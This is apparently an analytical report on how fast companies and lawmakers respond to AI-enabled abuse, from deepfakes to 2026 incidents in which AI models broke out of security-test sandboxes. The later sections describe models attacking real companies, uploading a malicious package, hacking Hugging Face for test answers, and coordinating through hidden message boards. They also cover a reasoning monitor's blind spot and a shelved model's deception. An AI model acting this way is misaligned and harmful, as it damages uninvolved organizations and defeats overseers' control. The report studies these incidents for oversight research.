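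Even a company that can apply a rule on its own server may enforce it incompletely. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) collected about two million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, after X restricted Grok in January 2026. It used an AI model and human checks to analyze some 50,000 conversations in which Grok had made an image. In about 3% of them, Grok had fulfilled a request to sexualize a real person without consent. Private individuals were almost a quarter of the targets, and the images kept appearing throughout the five weeks. The 3% figure is far below the share of sexualized images in early January, but those earlier counts did not establish whether the people shown had consented.

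App stores have banned nudification apps for years. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reports that test accounts registered to a 13-year-old boy could access 135 of these apps in October. Even after Apple or Google removed an app, it kept working on the test phones. A store's removal date is therefore the day new downloads stop, and existing users are unaffected.

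Enforcement against one site may also move abuse to others. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) tracked three sites, including the forum 4chan, after a major hub for sexual deepfakes closed and as American regulation approached. Posts and requests increased on all three, and the study found no sign of takedowns. Its data come from before the 48-hour duty took effect, so it cannot show whether the duty has changed anything.

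Protection can also begin before the date of a rule. X was deleting pictures within a day under copyright law before any federal law required it to remove sexual deepfakes, although only for people who could claim to own the picture. To find out when protection began, researchers would need regular tests that record when each item was posted, reported and removed. Truong and colleagues ask the EU to add the date of the report, which its database lacks, so that slow detection can be distinguished from slow decisions.

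## Estimating the lag from the pooled cases

The case records give enough dates to compare 13 responses. Each row below pairs an abuse with the company or companies that could restrict it, since companies facing the same abuse often acted at different times. Grok has two rows because X restricted its public account while the app and website stayed open. A dash in the last column means no American law aimed at the company's own part in the abuse had taken effect by December 5, 2026. In the other columns, a dash means the date is unknown or the step has not happened.

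| Case | Release | Onset | First restriction | Written rule | Evidence of enforcement | Legal duty (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swap pornography, Reddit | – | Dec 11, 2017 | Feb 7, 2018 | Feb 7, 2018 | – | May 19, 2026 |
| DeepNude, its developer | Mar 2019 | Jun 26, 2019 | Jun 27, 2019 | – | – | Aug 1, 2026 |
| Nudification apps, Apple and Google stores | Mar 2019 | Jun 26, 2019 | – | – | – | – |
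| AI answers, Stack Overflow | Nov 30, 2022 | Dec 5, 2022 | Dec 5, 2022 | Dec 5, 2022 | – | – |
| Cloned voices, ElevenLabs | Jan 23, 2023 | Jan 29, 2023 | Feb 1, 2023 | – | – | – |
| AI stories, Clarkesworld | Nov 30, 2022 | Feb 15, 2023 | Feb 20, 2023 | – | Mar 2023 | – |
| AI books, Amazon | Nov 30, 2022 | Feb 21, 2023 | Sep 18, 2023 | Sep 6, 2023 | – | – |
| AI search spam, Google | Nov 30, 2022 | May 1, 2023 | Mar 5, 2024 | Mar 5, 2024 | Apr 2024 | – |
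| Fake celebrity ads, Meta | – | Oct 2023 | Oct 2024 | – | – | – |
| Taylor Swift deepfakes, X | – | Jan 24, 2024 | Jan 27, 2024 | Feb 2018 | – | May 19, 2026 |
| AI music, Deezer | Apr 2024 | Jan 2025 | Jun 2025 | – | – | – |
| Grok account on X | Dec 24, 2025 | Dec 28, 2025 | Jan 9, 2026 | Feb 2018 | Jan 14, 2026 | May 19, 2026 |
| Grok app and website, xAI | Dec 24, 2025 | Dec 28, 2025 | None by Jan 22, 2026 | – | – | Aug 1, 2026 |

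Some of these dates required a choice. DeepNude launched in March 2019, according to Synced's *DeepFake Nudie App Goes Viral, Then Shuts Down* (2019), so the June release date given earlier was too late. ElevenLabs announced its trial version on January 23, 2023, according to Harrison Dupré's *Startup Shocked When 4Chan Immediately Abuses Its Voice-Cloning AI*. Conger and colleagues date the Grok paywall to January 8, while Nolan (2026) quotes the announcement from January 9. A one-day difference is a third of ElevenLabs' lag but hardly matters for Amazon's.

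The legal column leaves out the FCC's ruling on cloned voices, which binds callers but not voice companies. The column's August 2026 entries refer to Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, which an appeals court has since put on hold. British duties on intimate images began to apply to platforms 14 months before the American removal duty.

### Ranges and medians

The next table covers only cases in which the step happened after the abuse began.

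| Step | Cases | Range from onset | Median | Cases | Range from release | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First restriction | 11 | 0 days to 12 months | 12 days | 8 | 5 days to 15 months | 3 months |
| Written rule | 4 | 0 days to 10 months | 4 months | 3 | 5 days to 15 months | 9 months |
| Evidence of enforcement | 3 | 2 weeks to 12 months | 2–6 weeks | 3 | 3 weeks to 17 months | 3–4 months |
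| Legal duty | 5 | 5 months to 8 years 5 months | 2 years 4 months | 3 | 5 months to over 7 years | 7 months |

Six companies imposed their first restrictions within 12 days of onset, four took between 5 and 12 months, and only Reddit, at 58 days, fell in between. The median is at the edge of the gap between the fast and slow groups, so a small change in the list of cases can shift it substantially.

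The lag to a written rule depends on what counts as a new rule. X had banned sexual deepfakes years before the Swift and Grok waves, so neither wave has a lag. In *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), Google wrote that its older spam policy already covered generative AI and that the new one was "in the same spirit." If the older policy counts, three of the six rules existed before the abuse, and the median lag falls from four months to zero. Platforms commonly extend existing rules to AI content. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* counted eight platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, that separately stress that AI content must follow their existing terms. If the lag is counted from release, including the label rules at TikTok, YouTube and Meta would raise the median from 9 to 12 months.

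The short enforcement lags are misleading because most cases have no evidence that enforcement worked. Three cases do, but Clarkesworld's evidence is its editor's own account and Google's is a company figure without a published method. Only Grok's comes from outside researchers, and it shows a narrow success. Fontana and colleagues broke down the abusive edits that Grok still made in February and March 2026. Users asked it to make clothing more revealing in 60% of these conversations and to remove clothing or add nudity in 42%, but to put the person in swimwear in only 5%. X's January block had named bikinis, so it may have worked mainly against swimwear requests. Elsewhere, outside tests found safeguards failing after 25 months at ElevenLabs and after more than seven years in the app stores.

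For legal duties, the median lag is shorter when measured from the tool's release than from the onset of abuse. This would be impossible in a single case, because release comes before abuse. It happens here because the median from release leaves out Reddit and the Swift deepfakes, which have no release date. Two of the three remaining cases involve Grok.

### Adding the open cases

The medians above ignore companies that have not yet acted, which the Kaplan–Meier method includes. If n companies have imposed no restriction just before day t, and d of them act on that day, the share still without a restriction becomes

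S(t) = S(before t) × (1 − d/n)

Conger and colleagues found on January 22, 25 days after onset, that Grok's app and website still let users make sexual images in private. The date of xAI's first restriction on them is unknown, so the calculation treats this as the one open case, counting it as waiting until day 25 and excluding it after that. The app stores are left out because the dates when Apple and Google banned these apps are unknown. Deezer's five months count as 150 days and Meta's year as 365.

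| Days from onset | What happened | Still waiting just before (n) | Share without a restriction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stack Overflow acts | 12 | 92% |
| 1 | DeepNude's developer acts | 11 | 83% |
| 3 | ElevenLabs and X (Swift) act | 10 | 67% |
| 5 | Clarkesworld acts | 8 | 58% |
| 12 | X (Grok account) acts | 7 | 50% |
| 25 | Grok app and website leave, still open | 6 | 50% |
| 58 | Reddit acts | 5 | 40% |
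| 150 | Deezer acts | 4 | 30% |
| 209 | Amazon acts | 3 | 20% |
| 309 | Google acts | 2 | 10% |
| 365 | Meta acts | 1 | 0% |

On day 58, for example, one of five waiting companies acted, so the share yet to act fell from 50% to 50% × 4/5 = 40%. Half the companies had acted by day 12 and no other did until day 58, so any number between 12 and 58 days could serve as the median.

Adding or removing a single case, or redating one wave, can change the median substantially. It is 12 days without Meta and 58 days without Stack Overflow. Adding Spotify, which announced its rules about eight months after Deezer's first count of AI tracks, also gives 58 days. Adding Discord, which Sophos News (2018) reported had closed its deepfakes group in late January 2018, gives 46 days. Cases of Grok removing women's clothes had already surfaced in May 2025. If that is the onset, X took about eight months to restrict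 the account, and the median is again 58 days.

Sampling error is larger still. If the 11 dated cases were a random sample of independent waves, the interval from the third-shortest lag to the third-longest would contain the true median about 93% of the time. That interval is 3 to 209 days. The real uncertainty is larger because the cases are neither random nor independent. Three involve sexual images on X or rival platforms, and four share ChatGPT's release date.

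Including open cases changes the legal estimate much more. The five closed lags have a median of 28 months, but the other eight companies had waited between 23 and 89 months without a duty. After the two Grok cases close, 11 of 13 companies (85%) are still waiting. Deezer's case is still open at 23 months, the latest point observed, so it drops out of the calculation there. That leaves ten companies when the removal duty takes effect in the Swift case at 28 months, which lowers the estimated share still waiting to 76%. Six more open cases drop out before month 50, leaving three companies when Minnesota's ban ends DeepNude's wait at 85 months and the share falls to 51%. The share first falls below half at 101 months, when Reddit's wait ends and it reaches zero, so the estimated median is 8 years 5 months.

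The method assumes that open cases are typical, but lawmakers have little reason to regulate how a magazine handles AI-written stories. The median falls to 7 years 1 month if the calculation includes only the eight cases that involve fake images or voices of real people.

By these estimates, a company that decides to act quickly imposes a first restriction within days, while other companies take most of a year. New written rules usually take months. Laws have taken years, except where legislators had already drafted them for an earlier wave. The median time to working enforcement can't be estimated reliably because fewer than a third of the cases have reached it.

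### What might predict a fast response

Each of six plausible predictors fits some of the cases and fails in others.

| Predictor | Cases that fit | Cases that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Single control point | ElevenLabs and Clarkesworld, fast | Amazon and Google, slow |
| Legal liability | X, fast on copyright reports and silent on nudity reports | Stack Overflow and ElevenLabs, fast without a duty |
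| Commercial interest in the abused feature | Meta, slow on scam ads | DeepNude's developer, fast despite sales |
| Cheap stopgap | Clarkesworld's closure, X's search block | Amazon's cap, Reddit's ban |
| Sympathetic victims | Taylor Swift on X | Tom Hanks at Meta |
| Press attention | DeepNude, Discord | Amazon, Reddit |

Nearly all of the companies have a single control point, such as a form, a server or an index, so having one does little to distinguish them. Amazon could have capped uploads and Google could have removed pages at any time during the months they waited. Control may matter more before release. *Video Deepfake Abuse* traces misuse to developers who train realistic video models without filtering out sexual material, and to hosting sites that leave up models made for abuse. This is evidence about how much abuse follows a release, not about how fast a company will react.

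Legal liability seems to affect enforcement more than how soon a platform imposes its first restriction. In the 2024 audit, X removed every picture reported as copyright infringement within about a day and none of those reported as non-consensual nudity. In January 2026 it blocked some Grok images only in places "where it's illegal," according to a statement quoted by DW. But X already had legal duties in Britain concerning intimate images when the Grok wave began, and it still took 12 days to impose a paywall.

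Commercial interest can shape a restriction as well as delay it. ElevenLabs and X both began by blocking non-paying users. Lefkowitz (2026), cited by Fontana and colleagues, audited 43 incidents involving Grok and concluded that the paywall earned money from the feature without addressing its risk. DeepNude is the main exception, since its developers gave up a $50 product within a day. They were a small team with no other visible business to protect, and they could leave the market more easily than Meta could leave advertising.

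The difficulty of introducing a stopgap does not explain Amazon's delay, because the company already limited new titles and only had to lower the number. Ebook Friendly's *Amazon KDP self-publishers can't publish more than 3 books a day* reported that no limit had existed, but the Authors Guild noted that Amazon already had one and had never disclosed the figure. Measures that are easy to introduce can also be weak. When X blocked searches for Taylor Swift, people got around the block by putting quotation marks around her name (Newsday, 2024).

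Sympathetic victims may move legislators more reliably than they move companies. Senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act on January 30, 2024, six days after the Swift images spread (Snopes, 2024). Stack Overflow and Clarkesworld acted quickly without a famous victim, when the abuse was swamping their own staff and volunteers. In *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (NPR Illinois, 2023), Neil Clarke said that at the rate of growth he expected twice the usual number of submissions by the end of the month. Damage to the company's own work is therefore a seventh candidate, but Google took ten months to respond even though spam directly harms its search results.

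Press attention is the hardest to test, because the onset date is often the date of a press report, and every response then follows the press by definition. DeepNude is a partial exception. It was on sale for about three months without much notice, then closed within two days of the Motherboard article. But the coverage also advertised the program, and its creators said they had never expected it to go viral, according to *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019). Discord acted after Business Insider contacted it. Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) reports that on the day Reddit closed the deepfakes subreddit, it also closed older forums where users had shared Photoshopped celebrity pornography for years. Reddit had tolerated that abuse until the AI version drew attention, and even then it waited eight weeks after the first article.

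Six yes-or-no predictors allow 64 combinations, and there are 11 dated restrictions to test them on. The combination that fits best predicts a fast response when the company has a stopgap that costs it little revenue. It fails for Amazon and Reddit, which had such a stopgap but responded slowly, and for DeepNude, which responded quickly despite losing all its sales. The pattern comes from these same cases, so only new waves can test it.

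### Whether responses have become faster

Platforms have not become faster overall at imposing first restrictions. The median lag is four days for the six earliest waves, up to February 2023, and five months for the five later ones. That difference probably reflects the mix of cases, because the later group includes Google, Meta and Deezer. It is fairer to compare one company's responses to the same abuse, and Twitter, now X, responded faster to sexual deepfakes after the first case. It banned them about eight weeks after Motherboard's first report in 2017, blocked searches for Swift after three days in 2024, and restricted its own tool, Grok, after 12 days in 2026.

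The apparent fall in legal lags, from 101 months for the 2017 wave to 85, 28, 7 and 5 months for later ones, reflects when the waves began. All five lags ended between May 19 and August 1, 2026, so a later start was bound to give a shorter lag. Recent waves also can't yet have long lags, and those still without a law are left out of the closed cases. The real change is that laws already in force now cover new waves. Ofcom opened its case on X 15 days after the wave began because Parliament had passed the Online Safety Act two years before.

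In MediaLaws, Irene Kamara and Nalan Doğanci contrast the immediate reaction to Grok with the years in which nudification apps went largely unchecked. Besides the British, European and Californian investigations, they cite inquiries by Australia's online safety regulator and a Dutch court's order that Grok disable the function, issued after the organization Offlimits sued. The contrast holds for governments but not for the makers of the tools, since DeepNude's developer reacted in a day and X in 12. Apple and Google, which were as easy to reach in 2019 as X was in 2026, are a fairer comparison with X than the apps' anonymous operators, and there the contrast is sharp. But the quick steps against Grok mostly just opened cases, and Ofcom's was still unresolved 11 months later.

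Any trend in written rules can't be separated from the reuse of old ones. Enforcement can also weaken. Kamara and Doğanci report that Instagram found 95–96% of the bullying and harassment it acted on in 2024 before anyone reported it, but only 73.7% in the last quarter of 2025, after Meta loosened its automated moderation. Those figures cover all such content, most of it presumably not AI-generated.

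### What incident databases and policy trackers could add

More cases would narrow these ranges, and public databases already hold thousands of incidents, but they differ in what they keep. The AI Incident Database stores The Verge's article on ElevenLabs with its update of February 1, 2023, which dates the first restriction. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Tool Misused for Deepfake Hate Speech and Fraud* (2023), a machine-written record of the same episode, mentions only that the company was considering safeguards, so a researcher relying on it would find an acknowledgement but no restriction.

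The OECD's dates can cause more error than its gaps. *Authors Outraged by AI-Generated Book Scams on Amazon* groups 11 articles from September 29 to October 1, 2023, most of them repeating one story. Using the earliest date as the onset would make the abuse appear to start three weeks after Amazon's disclosure rule. The software also labeled two of the articles, which covered Amazon's new rules, as "Complementary Information" because they described responses and no new harm. Keeping only the incidents would discard the dates needed to measure a lag.

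Selection is the larger problem. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database: somebody must detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, record it and report it, and the database's maintainers must then find it and judge it within scope. If each filter let through half the cases, one in 64 would reach the database. The paper's example of a case very likely to pass is an American chatbot's shocking output that goes viral and leads the company to issue a statement. Because a public response helps an incident get into the data, a median lag computed from the database would probably be too short.

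Other biases affect which waves appear. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that 46.9% of the incidents in *AIAAIC*, another public collection, came from the United States and 5.9% from China. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that reliance on the media favors large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, found that gradual harms rarely produce a single event to report. Dependence on a chatbot is one example, and a slow rise in machine-written books would be just as easy to miss.

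Inferring trends from these sources is especially risky. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public interest in AI raises the number of reports in the AI Incident Database, while routine use makes each incident less newsworthy, and suggests that the second effect is much stronger. If so, the database is missing recent waves that reporters found unremarkable, along with any slow responses to them. Its report counts can't be used to check press attention, because Richards and colleagues found that the number of reports attached to an incident does not measure how much coverage it received.

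Policy trackers are better at dating government action. Digital Policy Alert lists five events in Ofcom's case against X between January 12 and October 14, 2026, each with a link to an official document. The tracker could fill much of the legal column in the pooled table and extend it to more countries. However, its list omits Ofcom's first contact with X on January 5 and X's own restrictions of January 9 and 14. One of the five entries concerns hate and terrorist content, so counting entries would overstate Ofcom's activity on Grok. Tracking platforms' own rules requires a different kind of record, such as Open Terms Archive's saved versions of company policies.

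## Responses to dangerous-capability incidents in 2026

In the platform cases, people used a generative tool to deceive, harass or spam others, and a company had to stop them. In July 2026, AI developers began to disclose more dangerous incidents, in which their own models had broken into the computers of organizations uninvolved in the security tests the models were undergoing. The same steps can be used to time the developers' responses, but the starting points differ. Most of the models were still in testing, so there is no release date to count from, and onset is the day of the first unauthorized access. Developers often learned of a break-in weeks or months later, so the date of discovery matters too.

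### Break-ins during security tests

Before releasing a new model, developers test how well it can hack to help decide which safeguards it needs. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to find secret text hidden on a fictional target's network. The testers switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests so they can measure everything the model can do. The main protection left for everyone else is the sandbox, a sealed computing environment.

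Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its model Claude affected real systems during tests that were meant to be offline. Irregular, a contractor that builds such tests, supplied the environments. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, copied credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then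 stopped after finding evidence that the system was real.

OpenAI was testing its models in a sandbox with no open internet connection. According to OpenAI (2026), the models reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied the sandbox with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

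### From break-in to disclosure

A dash in the table marks an unknown date.

| Developer | First break-in | Developer learns of it | Tests stopped | Public disclosure | Break-in to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July 11 | July 19–20 | July 19 | July 21 | 10 days |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April | July 24 | July 23 | July 30 | 3–4 months |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | July 23 | September 9 | 7–8 months |
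| Meta | – | by late July | – | August 5 | – |
| Google | May | late July | – | September 18 | about 4 months |

Once they knew what had happened, OpenAI and Anthropic responded faster than most platforms, half of which took 12 days or more from onset to a first restriction. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cyber tests that day. By the next day, a search of 141,006 test runs had found the three cases. Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27 and the public on July 30. The two victims it reached had not noticed the break-ins. Counted from the break-ins, Anthropic's first restriction took at least 12 weeks, which puts it among the slow responders.

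OpenAI stopped the tests eight days after the break-in, but its response time also depends on the starting point. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins its account in late May, when an internal team saw agents, the separate copies of a model that work on test tasks, leaving messages for one another in the package service and reaching the internet. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27 and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. By July 4 the agents had overloaded the service. OpenAI's security team opened an incident, rebuilt the service and let testing resume. The rebuild was complete on July 8, and the agents regained internet access and set up a new message board the same day.

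OpenAI took more than seven weeks to stop the tests, counting from the first observation in May. Nearly all of that time went to what Friedman called recognition, because OpenAI acted within hours once it understood the July 19 alert. The people who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. Platforms such as Amazon had the same trouble when complaints reached staff who could not change the rules.

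The disclosures also depended on one another. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before anyone had publicly tied it to OpenAI. OpenAI did so five days later, which prompted Anthropic's review, and Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular saying that Meta's incident had the same cause as Anthropic's. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google are therefore closer to one case than three. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had missed the July attack, the others might still be undiscovered.

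Google kept its incidents private for about seven weeks after learning of them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's model Gemini broke into three companies, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. Google confirmed this on September 18, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president, saying that the company had made sure the three victims knew.

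According to Willison (2026), Google did not tell the public because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it determined that a target was real. That is a fair argument about severity, but Anthropic's research model had also stopped on its own, and Anthropic published that case within six days of finding it.

### New rules for testing

Anthropic published a rule on August 31, 39 days after it stopped the tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company says it has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each one. Testers should state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," because a false claim that there is no internet can lead a model to treat real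 systems as part of the exercise.

Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, since agents that can't solve a task tend to look for a way around it. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

Before publishing the practices, Anthropic built software that blocks a model's action, ends the test and alerts a person if the model appears to be escaping. It then restarted its tests. It also paused higher-risk training exercises for several weeks, and some were still paused when it published the practices. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible for the break-in and delayed training runs.

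Anthropic revised its first explanation of the incidents after about six weeks. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the model, because Claude had written in its reasoning that the systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic said it should not have relied on those statements. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with added signs that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue.

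The revision matters because a better sandbox would not correct either fault. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident on August 4 in which it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model still took unauthorized actions, and no misconfiguration explained them.

The September assessment also added the fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This moved the earliest known break-in from April back to January. The July search had overlooked the set of files containing it, which Anthropic found while assembling records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

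It is harder to judge whether the new safeguards work. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says its new real-time monitors reliably catch such behavior. But a different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. These results come from Anthropic's own tests, and Google's figure for search spam was also self-reported. On August 26, five weeks after the disclosure, METR and the safety group Redwood Research published an independent account of the behavior of OpenAI's models. It covers what went wrong in July but does not assess whether the repairs work.

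### The developer as the control point

A developer running its own test has the same control over it that X had over Grok, and no paying customers would notice a change. If the developer stops the test, it loses only research time.

Even so, the developers had less control than it appears. At Anthropic, Meta and Google, a contractor ran the environment, so each side could assume that the other had closed the connection. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Anthropic wrote that neither company had known the connection was open, and that monitoring the logs in real time could have exposed the problem sooner. In a cloned-voice scam, the voice-tool provider, the phone carrier and the bank can similarly each assume that another company is handling the problem.

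Developers that publish their models' weights lose this control, and OpenAI expects open-source models will soon be about as capable as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

Outsiders see far less of these incidents than of platform abuse because the main evidence from the cyber tests is in private logs. On X, women found fake nudes of themselves and reporters could count the pictures. On August 7, two days after Meta's disclosure, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking for a time-stamped account of when Meta detected the activity, when it told the victim and whether any of its models had done this before (Senator Blunt Rochester's office, 2026). She set a deadline of September 7. Meta had told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

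### Holding models back

Almost every platform response followed harm, but developers took some of their 2026 measures before anyone had reported harm. Fortune (2026) reported that in April, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted organizations because the model was skilled at hacking. Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the exercises for faults, including some that rewarded cheating. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

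These precautions came three months before the first public disclosure, but after the January break-in, which nobody had noticed. Anthropic says the security work overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. Acting early did not help there because the company had misjudged where the danger would come from.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is a clearer case of restraint. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a September 28 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had scrapped the release after its researchers raised concerns. OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The model had shown what OpenAI considered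 high levels of deception, and it went beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

The restriction came before any customer had used the model, so the lag is negative. Only the date of the newspaper report is known, not the dates of the tests or the decision. Developers may also have shelved other models without outsiders hearing of it. The pause was short, since the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

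Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had both joined a call for slower AI development earlier in September (The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Anthropic says that one company can choose safety over speed in its own decisions, but that slowing the whole field requires industry and government to coordinate in a way that others can verify.

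On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would use the time for security and for alignment, which means making a model behave as intended.

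The six-week training delay probably gains very little time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic therefore waits two to three weeks for each day gained. Such a small effect is plausible if competitors keep training and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, as Amodei said it would. Like the models of takedown delay, the estimate depends on the forecasters' assumptions. It also leaves out what Anthropic achieves during the six weeks, so it is a poor measure of whether the delay makes the next model safer.

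### Weaknesses in encryption

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on December 5, 2026, disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Both sped up their own move to newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and now plan it for the first half of 2027. They said the weaknesses do not affect those standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

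The companies acted before any known abuse, but no one can calculate a lag from the statement because the discovery dates are secret. The government's response was visible slightly earlier. The Record reported that on December 2 the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up the same move.

Secrecy is easier to defend here than in Google's case, because naming a weak algorithm would tell attackers where to look. But a bank or hospital then cannot tell how exposed it is, and has to rely on the companies' and governments' assurance that it has time.

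### Governments

Official inquiries began quickly. By August 5, a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face breach, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena later that month. These steps, like Ofcom's first contact with X over Grok, collect information but impose no restrictions.

Federal testing of AI models was voluntary. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, though the announcement later disappeared from its website. In early August the White House invited developers to discuss a new voluntary framework for cybersecurity testing, which would exempt models with openly published weights. Blunt Rochester instead wanted binding requirements on testing standards, containment and disclosure.

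Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares lawmakers dealing with AI to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, but none had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

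Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so a regulator would make the kind of decision that OpenAI made alone about GPT-6.1 Astra. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see records that Blunt Rochester had to request by letter. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

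The legal step is therefore still incomplete 19 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress had passed it on December 4, they would not apply until June 2028, almost two years after the Hugging Face break-in. The Take It Down Act gave platforms 12 months to prepare for a much simpler duty.

On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His government will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, so a legal duty on developers in Britain will probably have to wait for those talks.

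## What the record supports as a forecast for more dangerous harms

Reference-class forecasting takes the spread of outcomes in similar past cases (the reference class) as a first estimate for a new case, then adjusts it for whatever is unusual about that case. The method comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people planning a project concentrate on its details and underestimate its cost and duration. A company that expects to write a rule against a new kind of abuse within two weeks may be making this mistake, since new written rules have usually taken months.

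Choosing the reference class requires judgment. The estimated chance that a particular aircraft will crash depends on whether one counts all aircraft, that model or that airline's fleet. A break-in by an AI model could likewise count as a platform failure, a computer crime or an industrial accident, and institutions respond to each at a different speed.

### Platform abuse as the class

Platform abuse is a natural reference class for forecasting harms from more capable models because the technology is related and some of the companies are the same. Google and Meta were among the slowest to restrict search spam and scam advertisements, and in 2026 both confirmed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. The cases are also dated, so a forecaster can count the days between the first incident and the first restriction.

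The main objection to using these lags as a forecast for more dangerous harms is that platform harms are mild. A shop can delete a fake book, and a search engine can demote a spam page. Sexual deepfakes are harder to undo because copies survive on other people's devices, but they still harm victims one at a time. The lags therefore partly reflect how long companies and lawmakers were willing to tolerate the harm. Meta, for example, kept charging advertisers it suspected of fraud. A company would probably act sooner if its product had killed people.

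Severity gives managers a reason to act once they understand a problem, but it does much less to help them notice it. OpenAI took seven weeks to stop its Hugging Face tests, and nearly all of that time passed before it recognized the problem. For a more dangerous harm, a forecaster could reasonably shorten the estimated time from recognition to action, but not the time to recognition.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a harm that a few companies control with one that nobody controls. They fitted the same kind of statistical model to 75 incidents with self-driving cars and 296 with deepfakes from the AI Incident Database. Reported car incidents rose sharply after fatal crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018, then returned to their usual level within 6 to 12 months. Uber suspended all its self-driving operations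 immediately after its crash. After adjusting for media attention and the spread of the tools, they found that deepfake incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months of the data.

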